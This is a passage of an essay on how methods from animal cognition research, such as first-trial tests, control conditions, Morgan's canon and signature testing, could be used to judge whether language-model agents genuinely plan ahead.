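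Researchers who train their own models can control which examples the models see. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The game has four possible opening moves, and the researchers who trained it left out every game that began with one of the four. The model did just as well on those games as on the others.

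Outside testers can't control a commercial model's training, but they can build problems in which a common habit leads to failure. Suppose an agent has to edit and save three files in an invented document system, where saving a file permanently locks every file below it in the list. The manual explains what each command does but gives no advice. An agent that works from top to bottom, as people usually do, locks the other two files with its first save and never succeeds. An agent that picks an order at random succeeds one time in six. To do better, an agent has to work out what each save will do and work from the bottom up. The tester should also run a version in which saving locks nothing, to check that the agent can use the commands. Testers need to change the rules for each study, because a published puzzle may end up in the next model's training data.

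Success on the first trial rules out learning during the test. A language model can learn from text in its context, so the tester should clear the agent's history and memory files before each run. An agent that learns only by trial and error will fail in the document system until it has seen the files lock. If an agent copies the folder and tries out the commands there first, it is using a tool to predict consequences, so the success should be credited to the agent and the tool together.

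Clearing the agent's memory also allows much larger samples. Each Eurasian jay had only one test trial per experiment, but an agent can face the same first trial hundreds of times. The margin of error is roughly 28 percentage points if it succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, but about 6 points if it succeeds in 140 of 200. However, repeated runs show only how one model handles one problem, so the tester also needs many different problems.

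### Needs not yet felt

Testing the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis requires a subject whose present desire differs from its future one, such as a jay that has just eaten its fill of one food. A language model has no appetite that rises and falls. A tester could try to imitate the conflict by telling an agent to free up storage today and reproduce last month's figures tomorrow, then checking whether it deletes the raw data. But both instructions are in the prompt from the start, and the agent feels neither as a need. This would be a reasonable test of look-ahead, but it would not show whether the agent can act against a present desire.

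It isn't clear that these agents have desires. Millière and Buckner discuss Butlin's argument that many of them count as agents because they adjust their behaviour to reach goals, but that most lack desires in a fuller sense because designers set those goals. Dropping this criterion barely affects the question of planning, because the hypothesis is about motivation.

### Choosing among useful options

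The strongest criterion in the animal experiments was choice among several valuable options. Its weakness was that a crow might pick the matching tool only because the apparatus reminded it of that tool. That explanation is much more plausible for a language model, because training on text teaches it which words go together.

For an agent, the options could be permissions. Before starting a long job, it may request only one of three: access to the customer records, access to the website, or extra storage. Each has been the right choice equally often in the past. In this job, a later step involves publishing a report online. An agent that always makes the same request will be right on a third of the jobs, but one that matches words will do much better, because "publish" suggests "website".

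The tester can catch the second agent by adapting a control that Boeckle and colleagues proposed, in which the experimenter destroys the apparatus before the crow chooses. The tester could add a note to the project files that the client has withdrawn the report. Website access is then useless, so a planner should choose a small alternative benefit, such as extra time, while a word-matcher will still request access. The note shouldn't mention the website, or the agent could respond to the wording alone. In another version, the client withdraws an unrelated report, and a planner should still request website access.

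### Spontaneous planning and transfer

Researchers don't agree on what makes an animal's solution spontaneous. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects definitions from studies of insight, the sudden solving of a problem. One requires only that the animal solve the problem without evident trial and error. In another, insight lets animals build mental scenarios before they act. In a third, insight is a spontaneous joining of behaviours the animal already knew, which it could do without predicting anything.

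Spontaneity can mean performing without trial and error, which the first-trial test already covers for an agent. It could also mean planning without being told to. A written plan is poor evidence of this, because developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Counting preparations is more informative. Suppose a later step in a job overwrites a file in half the runs but not in the other half. If the agent backs up the file in 80% of the first group and 78% of the second, it probably makes backups out of habit. If the figures are 80% and 10%, the later step is affecting whether it makes a backup.

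This test measures whether an agent tends to look ahead, not whether it can. An Asterisk essay on animal and machine minds compares the prompt "Let's think step by step" to hanging a tool from a branch where a gibbon can reach it. Older models often failed mathematical word problems without that prompt and solved them with it. A test of whether an agent can plan should therefore allow such help, as long as the prompt doesn't reveal the plan.

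Transfer across domains is useful evidence of planning in animals because a bird that stores food may have an inherited specialisation for doing so. If it also prepares tools for later use, that explanation becomes less likely. A language model has been trained on text about nearly every domain people write about, so good results in cooking, coding and travel could come from three separate sets of learned habits. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, treats these three domains as different environments but grants that a sceptic could count them as a single environment of text.

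The pattern of an agent's failures may be more revealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a proposal by Alex Taylor and colleagues called signature testing, in which researchers study a subject's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes. If an agent uses one planning process that can look four steps ahead, it should start to fail at about five steps whether the problem involves recipes, software or train tickets. If it relies on separate habits, it should get further in the settings it knows best. However, Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, and that other knowledge in the model overrides this mechanism when the two conflict. A general planning process could also be overridden in settings where the model has strong expectations, so uneven performance wouldn't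 rule one out.

### Rerunning the same choice

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that finding the mental cause of an animal's action requires knowing what it would have done if the circumstances had differed in specific ways. Experimenters can't observe this directly because they can't return an animal to the moment of choice. They have to compare different animals, or the same animal on different days, when its memory and hunger have changed.

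A tester can save an agent just before it chooses, make two copies and change one fact for one of them. Both copies have learned and done the same things up to that point, so any systematic difference in their choices must come from the changed fact. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester has to run each copy many times. The tester also has to restore the files, accounts and websites the agent was using, which is harder than restoring the model.

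### Morgan's canon and its critics

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes Tony, a fox terrier who let himself out of a garden by lifting the gate's latch with his head. Tony may have understood the latch, or he may only have learned to associate it with getting out. Under the canon, researchers would attribute an agent's behaviour to habit rather than planning whenever both fit the results.

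Critics object that there is no single scale of simplicity. When experiments showed that chimpanzees take account of what a rival can see, both sides claimed to have the simpler explanation. One side said that a single ability to understand seeing was simpler than a separate rule for every situation. The other said that rules about behaviour were simpler, because an animal that reads minds must also read behaviour. The same problem arises for networks. A short procedure for extending and checking routes may take fewer weights than the thousands of rules needed to replace it, even though planning sounds more sophisticated than habit.

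Some defenders of the canon argue instead from evolution that associative learning is widespread among animals and therefore more likely to explain any given case. Language models aren't part of that evolutionary history, but research on other neural networks gives some reason for caution. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe networks that recognise objects very accurately but fail when images are changed in ways that people can't see. The networks had been relying mostly on superficial features such as texture. Examples like this make shortcuts a serious possibility in any trained network, but they don't justify assuming a shortcut whenever the evidence is unclear.

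Researchers often call the simpler account the null hypothesis, which makes it sound like the default. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss reply that sceptics must explain why their hypothesis deserves that status. Habit and planning are both claims about how a subject works, and each should have to predict results. Even before the dispute is settled, a team that monitors agents for hidden plans might reasonably take precautions on weak evidence if missing a plan would be much worse than a false alarm.

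The philosopher Cameron Buckner accuses some researchers of measuring animals against an inflated picture of human abilities, a mistake he calls anthropofabulation. For example, they may require an animal to replay past events in its mind before they credit it with remembering them, although human memory is partly reconstruction. Researchers can correct for this by giving people the same test. Scarf, Smith and Stuart (2014), in *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down*, compared great apes with preschool children by the same criteria and concluded that some great apes, but not all, are capable of mental time travel. People should take the document test too, because if many of them lock the files on their first attempt, the same mistake by an agent is weak evidence that it can't plan.

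But holding both groups to the same standard doesn't help if the test is weak. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) argues that the raven experiment did not demonstrate planning and asks for experiments that explicitly test other explanations. If a subject can pass a test by association, apes, ravens and children may all pass it without planning, and their similar results don't make it a better test.

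Similarity to human behavior is even weaker evidence in language models than in animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that when two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. That argument depends on common ancestry. A language model resembles people because it learned from their writing, so we would expect some resemblance whether or not it works the way people do.

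### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish a subject's underlying ability (competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (performance). Voudouris and colleagues describe dogs that seemed unable to track a hidden reward because they followed the container in which experimenters had moved it. Other kinds of test now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects. Language models have had a similar problem with long sums, because they read digits in chunks that may not line up with hundreds and thousands. Grouping the digits from right to left greatly improved their answers.

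Success can be misleading too. Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, was responding to unconscious cues from people who knew the answer. A tester can similarly cue an agent, for instance by listing files in the order the agent will need them. Having a program write the prompts and shuffle the lists removes that cue.

A familiar answer can also keep a subject from using an ability it has. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models have given that answer even when the riddle says that the mother died in the crash. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer "two", although the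 Ark was Noah's. We don't conclude that they can't reason. Likewise, an agent that fetches a useless key may be able to plan but have failed to do so on that occasion.

Researchers could excuse every failure this way. Anyone who blames the test should name the obstacle, remove it and test again, as researchers did with the digits. If the agent still fails after they have removed every obstacle they can think of, it probably lacks the ability.

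### Whether behaviour can ever be enough

If an agent passes all of these tests, some philosophers would say that we already know enough to attribute a mind to it. Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best, and that what happens inside it is not directly relevant. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong version of this approach for language models. They argue that, by ordinary standards, these models answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions.

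An advantage of this approach is that we can use mental explanations to predict what an agent will do. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "it multiplies matrices" is true of everything a language model does, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do next. If we say that an agent expects the lower files to lock, we can predict that it will start at the bottom and that it will stop doing so if the manual changes. Grzankowski and colleagues also reject the argument that the mechanical description makes the mental one unnecessary. We can describe people in terms of nerve cells without denying that they have beliefs, and we should prefer the simpler of two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. Millière and Buckner similarly warn against inferring that predicting words is all a model can do from the fact that its first stage of training rewarded predicting words.

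Representationalists require the right internal states as well as the right behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein examine several theories of what such states must be like. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

Representationalists have the better case about planning, whatever we think about beliefs. An interpretationist can say that an agent wants to finish a report without knowing anything about its activations, but saying that the agent planned the report is a claim about how it arrived at its actions. Blockhead could produce the same actions from its database, and so could a network that had learned the right habit for every situation in the test. Behaviour can still be very strong evidence of planning, because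 a network that relied on habits would need more of them for each new kind of situation. But planning is a process, so researchers who can examine the process behind the behaviour should do so.

Examining a model's internals doesn't necessarily show whether it plans, because a model can represent the present accurately and use that representation without planning. When researchers changed Othello-GPT's internal record of a square, its next move changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using that record. But Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plays out sequences of future moves, and later studies suggest that it relies on a large collection of local rules.

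Gilestro proposes that people who deny that machines are intelligent should say what testable evidence would change their minds, before the results arrive. The same evidence should count in favour of a person or an animal. Those who claim that an agent plans should accept the same conditions. For the document system, both sides might agree on three results: the agent starts at the bottom under rules it has never seen, its activations represent the locked files before the first save, and changing that representation changes which file it saves first.

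We would credit a person with planning on the first result alone, so Buckner might object that this holds machines to a higher standard. The higher standard is justified here because we have other reasons to think that people plan, including our own experience of planning. We have to establish from the evidence that an agent plans, and its training on human writing makes human-like behaviour less reliable evidence of planning.
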